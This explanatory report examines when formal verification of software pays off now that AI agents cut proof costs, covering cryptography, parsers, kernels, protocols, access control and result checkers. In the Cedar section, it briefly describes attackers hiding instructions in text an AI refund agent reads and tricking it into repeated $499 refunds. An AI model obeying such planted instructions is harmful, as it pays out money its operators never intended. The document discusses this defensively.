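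The platform's owner may also gain less from verification than its customers do. If the owner has to refund only a tenth of the losses of 100 shops, it saves $1,000 a year and has no reason to spend $1,200 in the first year. Kleppmann's point that users bear much of the cost of bugs therefore still applies when proofs are cheap, although a lower price makes it easier to close the gap between what the owner spends and what it saves.

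Frequent changes are expensive mainly when they change the specification. The 25 measured updates to xv6 took 1.8% of the agents' time. If fees are proportional to time, each update cost about $2 with subscriptions, or $150 at the assumed token prices. Three updates to the official processor model took another 13.4 hours of agent time. These amounts are small compared with half a day of an engineer's time for every new rule. Long audits also force Apple's engineers to be conservative about updating their verified cryptographic library, according to Inc. Russia.

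At xv6's cost of $21 a line, the financial company that produces 250,000 lines a month would spend more than $5 million a month on verification. At 45 cents a line, which covers the model but no one's time, it would spend about $113,000. A bank might well pay the smaller sum, but it would get nothing like the xv6 theorem, because nobody would have designed the specifications.

### Cheaper ways to catch the same bugs

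The table compares a proof with no check at all, which overstates the proof's value. If tests and an automatic review would catch nine out of ten of these bugs, preventing the remaining tenth has to save enough to cover the cost of the proof.

Using a language such as Rust is often the cheapest substitute for proving memory safety. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, so a team generating a new component in Rust can get much of what Anthropic proved about 123 libraries. Proofs of memory safety make more sense for existing C code that nobody wants to rewrite. Rust doesn't fully replace them, since a safe Rust program can still crash and the compiler has bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the compiler could accept a program written entirely in safe Rust that accessed freed memory.

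Ordinary tests and fuzzing remain useful even with a proof. The head of the testing company Antithesis told Inc. Russia that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more flaws in the code. He has a commercial interest in testing, but the bugs in lean-zip's unproved archive parser also suggest that testing is still needed. A team that verifies a component should therefore expect to save only part of its testing budget.

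Fuzzing also improves when someone writes down what should be true, because a normal fuzzer detects crashes but not wrong answers. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a language model infers rules from the source code, for example that two parts of a program must use the same number of channels for a file. The system adds each rule to the code as an assertion, and a fuzzer searches for inputs that break it. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI agents.

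*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to Python. An agent reads a module's code and documentation, infers properties the functions should have, and writes tests that try random inputs. For `Withdraw`, one such property could be that the remaining stock plus the items sold equals the starting stock. Random tests need no loop invariants or proof, but they try only some of the inputs.

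Bounded model checking is closer to a proof. The checker examines every possible run of a program up to a fixed limit, such as ten rounds of each loop, and reports a counterexample if it finds one. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines it with language model agents to check AI-generated systems code, which usually comes without a specification. The agents work out what each function requires of its callers, and the solver does the checking. This method doesn't need loop invariants, but with a limit of ten rounds it misses any bug that first appears after the tenth.

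### Twenty-one known bugs

In a test described by Help Net Security, Anthropic compared four ways of using AI to find logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. The researchers chose 21 bugs that came to light between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli).

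The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before the fix. It had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of the inputs gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. In the blind trials, the model had to infer which rules the code should follow, while in the informed trials the researchers gave it the rule.

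| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, made without a proof checker. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and uses a solver to find inputs that reach a particular line. The model found the 13 bugs in that row while reading the source code, so the result is mostly due to the reading.

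Stating the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found, and raised the number that informal proofs found from 8 to all 21. Neither method required a formal proof. A team that can't afford verification may therefore get the most for its money by writing down what each component must do and giving that to an AI reviewer.

The informed scores are higher than a team should expect, though, because the researchers knew the bug and supplied the one rule that it broke. A team writing a specification in advance has to think of all the rules, and may forget the one that a bug breaks. The blind scores could also be too high, because the models may have already known some of the bugs. When Anthropic asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. In blind review, the newer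 Mythos 5.2 found 15 of all 21 bugs, and five of the nine that no model recognised.

Finding every known bug also doesn't show that no others exist. The runs found 316 bugs outside the benchmark, all in old versions of the software, and 127 of them were apparently still unknown to the maintainers. A formal proof would have ruled out every violation of the stated rules. Eight of the 21 bugs were in image-png, which is written in Rust, so using a memory-safe language did not prevent them.

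Once the rules exist, a review and a formal proof can use the same specification, so the proof adds only the value of preventing losses from bugs the review would miss. The platform with 100 shops loses $10,000 a year. If an informed review catches 20 out of 21 of the relevant bugs, about $480 of that loss remains. A proof of `Withdraw` costs a few dollars, so it would still be worth having. If a component needs a new framework and months of an expert's time, the proof would cost far more than $480, and the team should stop at the review.

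Formalising a program can be worthwhile even if nobody finishes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the code of a software kit in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Later tests can also compare the program's output with the formal model's. None of this shows that the code is correct, but it spreads the effort of writing the specification over several uses.

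### What is shifting the balance

Falling model prices reduce the cost of a proof, but they also improve its substitutes, such as AI review. In Anthropic's blind review test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. If this continues, a good AI review will leave fewer bugs in unverified code for a proof to prevent. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that startups hope to cut verification from years of expert work to hours or days, but that somebody must still write the specification first. Cheaper models help less with writing the specification.

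Cheaper attacks, however, strengthen the case for verification, because a bug costs more if somebody is likely to exploit it. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic took under a day and less than $2,000 to turn a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an attack that gives full control of the machine. In another test, Claude Mythos Preview made working exploits from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 72.4% of trials, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6. The researchers had removed the browser's other defences, so the figure overstates the danger to an ordinary user. Still, leaving a rare bug in software that attackers can reach is no longer cheap, even if no customer would hit it by accident.

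Human attention is still scarce. Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, but by late May 2026 outside experts had reviewed only 1,900, and 97 fixes had reached the projects. The experts confirmed 91% of those they reviewed, though these were probably among the better candidates. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. It rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating. Every report therefore takes time from somebody who knows the software. In a July survey of more than 80 security leaders, 37% said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they can fix.

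With a proof, people read a specification instead of a queue of bug reports, but reading the specification also takes time. The statement of xv6's console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, in addition to the official processor model, while the kernel has 6,657 lines. Of the definitions, only 1,591 lines describe what the system should do. Most of the others describe the memory and devices, and another project could reuse them. The saving is therefore modest when a small program is read only once, but it grows with every edit that leaves the definitions unchanged, because a reviewer would otherwise have to reread the code.

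## Which kinds of components can be verified, and which cannot?

For xv6, the definitions a reviewer has to read are about 70% as long as the kernel. The ratio is much lower for cryptographic code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,680 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Their core specification has 2,827 lines, about one for every six lines of code. A team can learn a lot about whether a component suits verification by estimating this ratio.

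### Four tests for a component

A component suits verification if its specification is much shorter than its code, its interface is stable, engineers can model its environment, and a failure would be expensive.

The quantum-resistant key-exchange method ML-KEM easily passes the test of length. Its core specification has 308 lines and SymCrypt's Rust code has 2,349, partly because the code includes fast versions for different processors, which the specification doesn't need. A shop's discount rules fail this test. "Members get 10% off, except on books" is about as long in a specification as in a program, so a proof would only compare two copies of the same rule.

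The hash function SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, has a stable interface because a published standard fixes its output for every input. PDF also has a well-maintained standard, but many real files break it. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, explains that people blame the PDF reader when a file won't open. Every reader therefore repairs faulty files in its own way, so two readers can show the same file differently. After several years of work on PDF, Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. The specification it produced described neither what PDF readers do nor what people agree the readers should do.

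Engineers can model a kernel's environment because it is mostly hardware, and chip designers publish what each instruction does. They cannot do the same for a program that collects prices from other companies' websites, because those companies can change their pages at any time without notice.

Verification is worth its cost for a hypervisor, the program that keeps a cloud company's customers apart on a shared computer. A function that shows the day of the week in a photo app would be easy to verify, but it isn't worth the cost because nobody loses much if it is wrong. Cheaper proofs make it worthwhile to prevent smaller losses, but they don't help with PDF, where the difficulty is knowing what to prove.

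Galois makes the same distinction with two hypothetical projects. Verifying the whole GCC compiler would be extremely expensive, but people know how to go about it. Nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

### Cryptography

Cryptographic code passes all four tests, and verified versions are already in wide use. In *HACL\**, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues describe a C library that they proved to be memory-safe, functionally correct and protected against leaking secrets through timing. Their proofs of correctness use short specifications based on published standards. The library became part of a project by Microsoft Research, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. In *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective on that project, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues report that the library has 245,000 lines of source, from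 which the tools produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel use cryptographic code from the project.

AI agents have made this work much faster. Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM when they began. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. They estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust.

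One of the bugs they found was in a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It collects every bit in which the lists differ into a number d, subtracts 1 using 32-bit arithmetic, shifts right by 16 places, and keeps the last 8 bits. If the lists are equal, d is 0, so subtracting 1 wraps around to 32 ones and the function returns 255. If they differ, d − 1 is less than 2¹⁶, so the shift leaves 0.

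The code shifted by 8 places instead of 16. If the lists differ somewhere in each of the 16 bit positions, d is 65,535. Shifting 65,534 by 8 places gives 255, so the function reports that two different lists are equal. The mistake is a single number in a short function, but it could make the program return a value that depends on a secret after a failed check.

The SymCrypt proofs still don't cover timing leaks. The programmers wrote the code in a style that avoids these leaks, but this isn't proven, so the SymCrypt team tests the compiled library for them. The proofs also exclude the C code that connects the Rust to the rest of the library. Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. On the test machine, the main ML-KEM operations ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as SymCrypt's older C version, although the verified SHA-2 code was up to 40% slower.

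### Parsers and file formats

A parser turns incoming bytes into data a program can use, so it is often the first code an attacker reaches. EverParse, also from Project Everest, takes a description of a binary format and generates a C parser with a proof.

The central property is a round trip. Let s be the function that writes a message as bytes, and p the function that reads bytes. For every message a and every sequence of bytes b that the parser accepts:

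*p(s(a)) = a*

*s(p(b)) = b*

The program can therefore read back whatever it writes, and an attacker cannot change the bytes of an accepted message without changing its meaning.

*Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* adds proofs of memory safety and protection against double fetches. Suppose a customer's virtual machine sends its host a message through shared memory. The host reads a length of 10 and accepts it. The customer then changes the length to 10,000, and the host reads it again and copies the data using a length it never checked. EverParse prevents this attack by proving that the parser never reads the same part of a message twice.

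Since 2021, code generated by EverParse has checked the headers of every network message that enters or leaves Microsoft Azure's network virtualisation system. According to Ahman and colleagues, about 5,000 lines of format descriptions produce 30,000 lines of C, which ran for five years without incident. Nobody has had to edit the C by hand, because engineers change the description and regenerate the parser.

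By design, some formats don't allow an exact round trip for every message. In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) verified a parser for the format that 5G phones and base stations use. New versions of 5G add fields to old messages, and an older phone must skip the fields it doesn't know. In one real message, the phone would read 33 bits, drop the new field, and write the rest back as 8 bits. This is correct behavior, but it breaks the rule s(p(b)) = b. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the exact round trip only for messages without unknown fields. For the others, they prove only that the phone can write the message out again.

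Their parser is about four times slower than ordinary C libraries, so they offer it as a reference for testing other parsers. Used this way, a verified component can improve products that don't include it. They compared their parser with 11 others and found 20 types of inconsistency, some of which led to working attacks on open-source 4G and 5G software.

### Compilers, kernels and hypervisors

CompCert had shown by 2009 that it was possible to verify a realistic compiler. The main obstacles to verifying more compilers are the speed of the compiled code and the need for a definition of the source language. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* quotes CompCert's developers as saying that the code it generates runs about 20% slower than GCC's at the highest optimisation level. Rust has no finished specification, so in practice a Rust program means whatever the existing compiler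 makes it do, and nobody can prove that compiler correct without a separate definition of the language.

In the essay, AI agents avoid both problems by writing RISC-V assembly directly, with proofs in Lean. One routine adds two 256-bit numbers, a and b, in 30 instructions, and its specification states that a + b replaces b in memory. This approach removes the compiler, but the program then runs only on RISC-V processors.

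Small kernels can be verified, as seL4 and xv6 show. AWS took this approach with a commercial hypervisor by putting the code that isolates customers from each other in a small component. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) that the component was running on all of AWS's Graviton5 servers. AWS proved that the component is memory-safe, never stops on a run-time error and meets its specification. It also proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a customer's private data.

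AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that the engineers designed the component for verification from the start, yet the proof is still 330,000 lines long (AWS, 2026). The proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but not yet every major part of the component. It also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists concurrency as another obstacle, noting that the multicore version of seL4 has no proof. The xv6 proof, which covers eight cores, has since shown that this obstacle can be overcome, though it took two experts to design the method.

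### Protocols

A distributed protocol lets several computers act as one, even if some of them fail. Its central properties are usually easy to state. For a protocol that chooses the next entry in a shared record, safety means that no two working computers choose different entries, and liveness means that they eventually choose one. Before 2016, IronFleet proved both properties for several systems, including one based on Paxos, a well-known protocol of this kind.

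Security protocols involve assumptions about failures and unproved network code, and they also require a proof that an attacker cannot break the design. The Project Everest team wanted to prove this for the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on secret keys. The team wrote a detailed proof of the design on paper, but its priorities shifted and it never connected that proof to the code. A later project, Bert13, completed a proof for a different implementation.

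Although the work was unfinished, the Everest team found flaws in the draft TLS 1.3 standard while modelling it, and the standards body fixed them before publication.

### Smart contracts and zero-knowledge systems

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money. Smart contracts are good candidates for verification because the rules for executing each instruction are precise, and because errors are expensive when nobody can reverse a payment.

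The best-known failure involved a contract called the DAO. Suppose a contract owes an account 10 coins and sends them before setting the amount owed to 0. If the recipient is also a program, it can request the money again as soon as the coins arrive. The contract still records 10 coins as owed, so it pays a second time. A proof that the contract never pays an account more than it is owed would fail on this code, but would succeed if the contract set the amount to 0 before paying.

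The underlying blockchain has its own rules. Monad, a blockchain for which Category Labs develops software, accepts transactions before executing them. It checks whether a customer can pay the fee using a balance that is a few blocks old. To make this safe, Monad reserves up to 10 coins in each account for fees.

An early design of Monad checked this reserve only for the sender of a transaction. But Alice can authorise a program to act for her account, and Bob's transaction may call that program and empty the account. By then, Monad might already have accepted Alice's next transaction, whose fee the reserve was meant to cover. Execution would then stop, halting the whole chain. Category Labs found the mistake in 2025, before anyone had written the code, while proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. A violation of a similar rule halted another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.

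That proof was about a model of the code. When programmers wrote the real code, they misunderstood how another new feature read balances, and a computer on Monad's test network crashed. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the model, but the corresponding Rust check still had no proof in mid-2026. The main theorem also assumes seven properties of the code that executes transactions.

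Zero-knowledge systems such as SP1, which prove that a program ran correctly, also pass all four tests, but passing doesn't guarantee a careful proof. Of the 62 instructions that SP1's makers announced as verified, Gunton counts complete and correct proofs for 51. Three had no theorem, and another had a vacuous one because a copying error required the same value to be both 0 and 1. Four instructions that load two or four bytes had specifications for loading one byte.

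### Business logic, interfaces and outside services

Ordinary business software rarely has a complete specification, because nobody has decided every case. Suppose a shop gives members 10% off and delivers orders over $50 for free. A member orders goods for $52 and pays $46.80 after the discount. The rules don't settle whether delivery is free. A programmer may decide this without noticing, by putting the delivery check before or after the discount, whereas writing a formal specification forces someone to choose.

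Galois has often tried to get such decisions from clients. Some hand over two slides as the specification of a giant system, and others hand over a 7,000-page requirements document. When the code differs from the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that the rule changed six months ago. AWS could verify its authorization engine because the rules for granting access are precise, unlike most companies' refund rules.

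User interfaces are harder still to verify. A team can prove that a program never deletes a file until the user has pressed "Confirm", but not that people will understand the question. Category Labs also found user-friendliness hard to define, but it identified one provable part of it, that Monad should reject a transaction only if accepting it could leave a later one unable to pay its fee. An internal review had found needless rejections that this rule would have prevented.

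Code that depends on outside services can be verified, but only under assumptions about those services. Suppose a shop asks a payment company to charge a customer and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the shop tries again, the customer may pay twice. If the payment company promises to ignore repeated requests with the same order number, the shop can prove that its code always reuses the number when it retries, so nobody pays twice as long as the company keeps its promise.

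Somebody has to choose that assumption. Klaus and colleagues found that their AI provers handled routine steps well, but they treat choosing assumptions about an external interface as a design decision rather than a proof search. Category Labs can hope to prove its seven assumptions one day because it owns the code they describe, but the shop has no access to the payment company's computers.

### Legacy programs and learned models

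Large old programs are often hard to verify for several reasons. Banks and governments still run a lot of software in COBOL, a language from around 1960 that suppliers have extended in many incompatible ways. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a 1990s attempt to define COBOL mathematically, which covered only 40% of the language. An AI agent could translate an old program into a newer language, but proving the translation correct would require the missing definition of COBOL.

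A proof about the compiled program would avoid that problem, as it did for xv6, though it would need a model of the old computer. Establishing what the program should do is harder, since the people who wrote it may have retired long ago. Microsoft had a milder form of this difficulty with the undocumented behaviour of its own Windows components. Ahman and colleagues report that working out the specification of existing software can take substantial effort. Their tools generated test messages to help compare a draft specification with the real component.

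Learned models, such as neural networks, have no specification of the right answer. For example, a company might train a model to spot scratches in product photos because nobody can define a scratch in terms of pixels. A proof can therefore establish only narrower properties, for instance that a tiny change to a photo does not change the model's answer.

A toy model looks at the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and reports a scratch if 2x − 3y is above 0. If each brightness changes by at most 0.1, the score changes by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a photo with a score of 0.8 will still count as scratched. In a large network, errors in such bounds build up from layer to layer until the result is too loose to use, and more exact methods take far more computing time. Even an exact result would not show that the product really has a scratch. But the code that loads the photo and acts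 on the answer is ordinary software and can have its own proof.

| Component | Is full functional correctness realistic? | Example | Main obstacle to more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | HACL* in Firefox, ML-KEM in SymCrypt (2026) | Timing leaks and unproved C code around it |
| Parsers | Yes, if the format is well defined | EverParse in Azure (since 2021) | Formats such as PDF that each program reads differently |
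| Compilers | Yes | CompCert (2009) | Slower output and languages without a full definition |
| Kernels and hypervisors | Yes, for small ones | seL4 (2009), Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) | Size and accurate models of the hardware |
| Distributed protocols | Yes, with assumptions about failures | IronFleet (before 2016) | Unproved network code |
| Smart contracts and zero-knowledge systems | Yes, for individual parts | Monad's fee rule (2025), 51 SP1 instructions (2025) | Connecting the parts and removing assumptions |
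| Business logic | Seldom | AWS's authorization engine (2024) | Undecided and changing rules |
| User interfaces | No | Single rules, such as "confirm before deleting" | No definition of "easy to use" |
| Code that uses outside services | Only if the services behave as assumed | "Nobody pays twice", given the payment company's promise | No access to the other company's code |
| Large legacy programs | No, apart from separable pieces | Network formats in Windows (2021) | Missing language definitions and forgotten purposes |
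| Learned models | No | Limits on the effect of small changes | No definition of the right answer |

### Small guarantees for almost any program

The strongest objection to verifying software in general is that most of it has no agreed specification. Galois doubts that most systems can even have a precise, coherent one. It predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

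The difficulty of fully specifying a browser is a good argument against trying to prove its full correctness, but a weaker one against proving individual properties. For example, the requirement that a web page must not make the browser write outside its memory can be stated without a full specification. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, so proving this property alone would be valuable. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries also needed no new specifications, because the libraries already had fuzz tests.

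People can usually agree on a few business rules too. A payroll program may contain thousands of disputed details, but everyone will accept that the payments must add up to the amount leaving the bank account. Galois hopes for specifications that work like tests, which are useful immediately and don't require a complete description of the system. Ahman and colleagues similarly found in their deployments that engineers valued removing whole classes of vulnerabilities, even without a guarantee about the entire system.

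Even a weak property can take a lot of work to prove. As with seL4's invariants, the proof of "stock is never negative" is manageable if only `Withdraw` and a few other functions can change the stock record, but much longer if 200 can. A team generating new software can restrict that access from the start, but adding the restriction to an old program is much harder.

Galois is sceptical that requiring a rigorous specification before every project would be worth the cost. That scepticism still seems right for a complete specification, even if a model writes the first draft, because people would have to decide all the unsettled cases. Deciding on three or four rules that the software must never break is much less work.

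### How large a program can be

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the largest program that people could fully verify. It assumes that effort grows with the square of the number of lines, and takes seL4 as its only reference, at 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. For a program of n lines, this gives:

*effort in person-years = 20 × (n / 10,000)²*

The formula gives 2,000 person-years for a program of 100,000 lines and 320 million for one the size of Linux, which has about 40 million lines. The article treats 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of the effort to write Linux, as the most that anyone might spend. With that budget, it considers programs of roughly 100,000 lines feasible without AI, 500,000 with AI that makes the work ten times faster, and a million with AI that makes it a hundred times faster.

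xv6 offers a rough check on the speed-up. The formula predicts nearly nine person-years for its 6,657 lines, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed less than one. That suggests a factor of about ten, although the two kernels' theorems cover different things. But few organisations would spend 7,500 person-years on a proof. With a budget of 100 and the same factor of ten, the limit is about 70,000 lines. That would be enough for the compression library zlib, at 55,000 lines, but the database SQLite has 156,000 and would take almost 500 person-years.

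Project Everest shows that the total number of lines is a poor guide by itself to whether software can be verified. Its code and proofs came to about 1.3 million lines, and a server can rebuild and recheck everything in about two hours. HACL*, its cryptographic library, alone produces almost as much code as SQLite contains. The team could verify this much code because a cryptographic library consists of many algorithms that hardly depend on each other, so adding one doesn't make the existing proofs harder. Ahman and colleagues also found that companies adopted separate components more readily than large systems they had to install as a whole.

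Full proofs of programs with closely connected parts, such as seL4 and xv6, have mostly covered around 10,000 lines. Estimates for a single program of 200,000 or a million lines are extrapolations from these proofs, and they depend heavily on how well the program divides into separate parts.

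## Does a verified core protect the rest of the system?

If full proofs are practical only for programs of around 10,000 closely connected lines, most of a large system will stay unproved. A verified core can still protect the system by confining the unproved code, deciding which of its actions to allow, filtering the data that reaches it, or checking its results before anyone uses them.

### Isolating unproved code

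A kernel controls which memory and devices each program can use. If the kernel is correct, a faulty program can damage only what the kernel lets it use.

The best-known test of this idea is HACMS, the DARPA programme that used seL4 to protect military vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a Red Team of professional hackers attacked each vehicle before and after the programme's changes. The hackers had the source code and all the documents, but no physical access. At the start, they found serious flaws in every vehicle within six weeks. They took over a quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands.

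In the second phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and a camera application, both unverified. The Red Team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. In six weeks, it could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. One attack destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team later attacked Boeing's Little Bird helicopter with the same access while two test pilots were flying it, and failed again.

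A failed six-week attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but it tests things that the proof assumes, such as whether the engineers set up the partitions correctly. According to DARPA, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines using formal methods, so the trials don't show that a small verified core would have protected the original software.

Isolation also did not protect the camera application itself. If the flight software had relied on the camera to avoid trees, the Red Team could have sent false pictures to the flight software without leaving the partition.

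Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to consider every possible instruction to prove that no program can corrupt the xv6 kernel. Before running a program, the kernel switches the processor to a restricted mode in which the program can reach only its own memory. After each instruction, either the program is still running in restricted mode or the processor has returned control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. Repeating this argument covers runs of any length. One instruction surprised the researchers because it lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep, but it turned out to be harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core.

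A hostile program could also attack the kernel through its own file, which specifies where in memory the program should be loaded. A very high address might make the kernel try to use a page that is already taken, which would crash the kernel. The proof shows that this can't happen, because the kernel would first have to allocate memory for all the addresses below that page, and the machine doesn't have enough memory.

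All this protects the kernel, but an ordinary program can still change the user's files. The researchers therefore added a sandbox to xv6 that blocks six system calls, including those for opening files, deleting them and killing other programs. A sandboxed program can modify files only through the file descriptors it inherited, which refer to files that were already open when it started. If a user directs the program's output to a file, the program can still fill that file with nonsense.

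The program can also print anything on the console until the computer restarts. It can request memory and start copies of itself. Because the xv6 proof doesn't cover progress or leaks, the program might slow everything else to a halt or obtain other programs' data. seL4 has a proof against such leaks for suitably configured partitions, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

### Deciding what unproved code may do

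Some components can't work in isolation. An AI agent that handles refunds needs access to the payment system, so the system needs a way to control which payments the agent may make.

Developers can write such rules in Cedar, Amazon's access-control language. Each rule permits or forbids certain actions, and Cedar's engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a service that puts Cedar between AI agents and the tools they call. AWS treats the language model as untrusted because an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads. The service allows a tool call only if the rules permit it, regardless of the model's output.

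Unlike the authorization engine that AWS verified in Dafny, Cedar has a proof only for a model of its engine. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes a 1,673-line model in Lean and proofs that, for example, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule and the order of the rules makes no difference. The production version has 15,693 lines of Rust. To check that the two agree, the engineers run both on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and look for different answers. Purely random rules would mostly refer to users and files that don't exist, so one of the generators first creates a consistent set of users and files and then generates rules about them.

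Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21. Of those 21, ten were found by comparing the Rust code with the model, and 11 by testing properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether a rule stays the same when the program prints it and reads it back.

This is a weaker guarantee than a proof about the Rust code, since the tests could miss a rare case in which the engine allows a forbidden request. In 2024, the engineers judged that tools for verifying Rust were not yet good enough. That reason is much weaker now that Ho and colleagues have verified more Rust for SymCrypt than all of Cedar contains. They used Aeneas, one of the tools the Cedar engineers had considered. The project page from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Cedar, still describes testing against the model.

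A gatekeeper can't stop an agent from misusing permissions it rightly has. One of AWS's example rules permits refunds of less than $500. A dishonest customer can trick the agent into paying out $499 again and again without breaking that rule.

The decision also depends on where the data comes from. Another of AWS's rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The agent supplies the order date in its request, so a wrong date can get a late refund approved unless the payment tool checks the date itself. A customer's membership level is safer, because it comes from a login token that the model can't change.

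People can get the rules wrong too. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives no bulk discount on limited-edition products. Somebody then limits that exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis tool compares the old and new rules mathematically and reports that the new ones allow more, but a person still has to decide whether that was intended.

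### Filtering what comes in

A verified parser protects the code behind it by rejecting malformed input. One that accepts only positive whole numbers would have stopped the request for −3 items that corrupted the shop's stock count.

Fisher and colleagues report that in the first phase of HACMS, researchers proved that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed. But the trial can't show how much security the proofs added, because the original quadcopter had none and ordinary password protection would probably have stopped the first attack too.

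*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that a well-formed message can also do harm if the protocol allows it. An attacker who has stolen valid credentials could order the quadcopter to fly into a building. The paper notes that few people have adopted the verified autopilot.

The HACMS researchers later added a second barrier that doesn't depend on recognising bad messages, a geofence module that takes over when the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. They proved the helicopter's version functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave its zone, but a geofence does not prevent a crash inside the zone.

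### Checking each result

The three mechanisms described so far don't ensure that the unproved code gives correct answers. For some tasks, however, a small proved program can check every answer, as CompCert does when it assigns variables to registers. Sorting illustrates why this works.

Suppose an AI system has generated a very fast sorting function that nobody understands. A checker receives the original list and the result, and tests two conditions:

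1. No number in the result is larger than the one after it.
2. Every number appears as often in the result as in the original list.

For the list 5, 3, 5, 1, it would treat these results as follows:

| Result | In order? | Same numbers? | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | No, one 5 is missing | Reject |
| 1, 5, 3, 5 | No | Yes | Reject |

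Only one list can meet both conditions, because the smallest number has to come first, the next smallest second, and so on. Any list the checker accepts is therefore correct, however the sorter produced it, so only the checker needs a proof.

The sorter can make the second condition easier to check by also reporting each number's original position. For the result 1, 3, 5, 5, it would report positions 4, 2, 1 and 3. The checker looks up each position in the original list. If every number matches, no position is repeated and the lists are equally long, they contain the same numbers.

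In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call this extra evidence a witness. One of their examples amounts to seating people at two tables so that no two rivals sit together. If this is possible, the witness is a seating plan. Otherwise, it is a ring of an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. People around the ring would have to alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) proved the correctness of checkers for such witnesses in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms.

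The same approach can remove SMT solvers from the trusted computing base. A user of Dafny or Verus normally has to trust the solver when it finds no counterexample. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, used AI agents to extend the solver Z3 so that it also writes a certificate, and to build certificate checkers that are proved correct.

Here is a small certificate. Suppose the solver reports that no values of x and y make all four of these statements true:

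1. *x or y*
2. *x or not y*
3. *not x or y*
4. *not x or not y*

The certificate's first step combines statements 1 and 2. If x were false, statement 1 would require y to be true and statement 2 would require y to be false, so x must be true. The next step uses statements 3 and 4, which together require y to be both true and false when x is true. The checker only follows these steps, without searching, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

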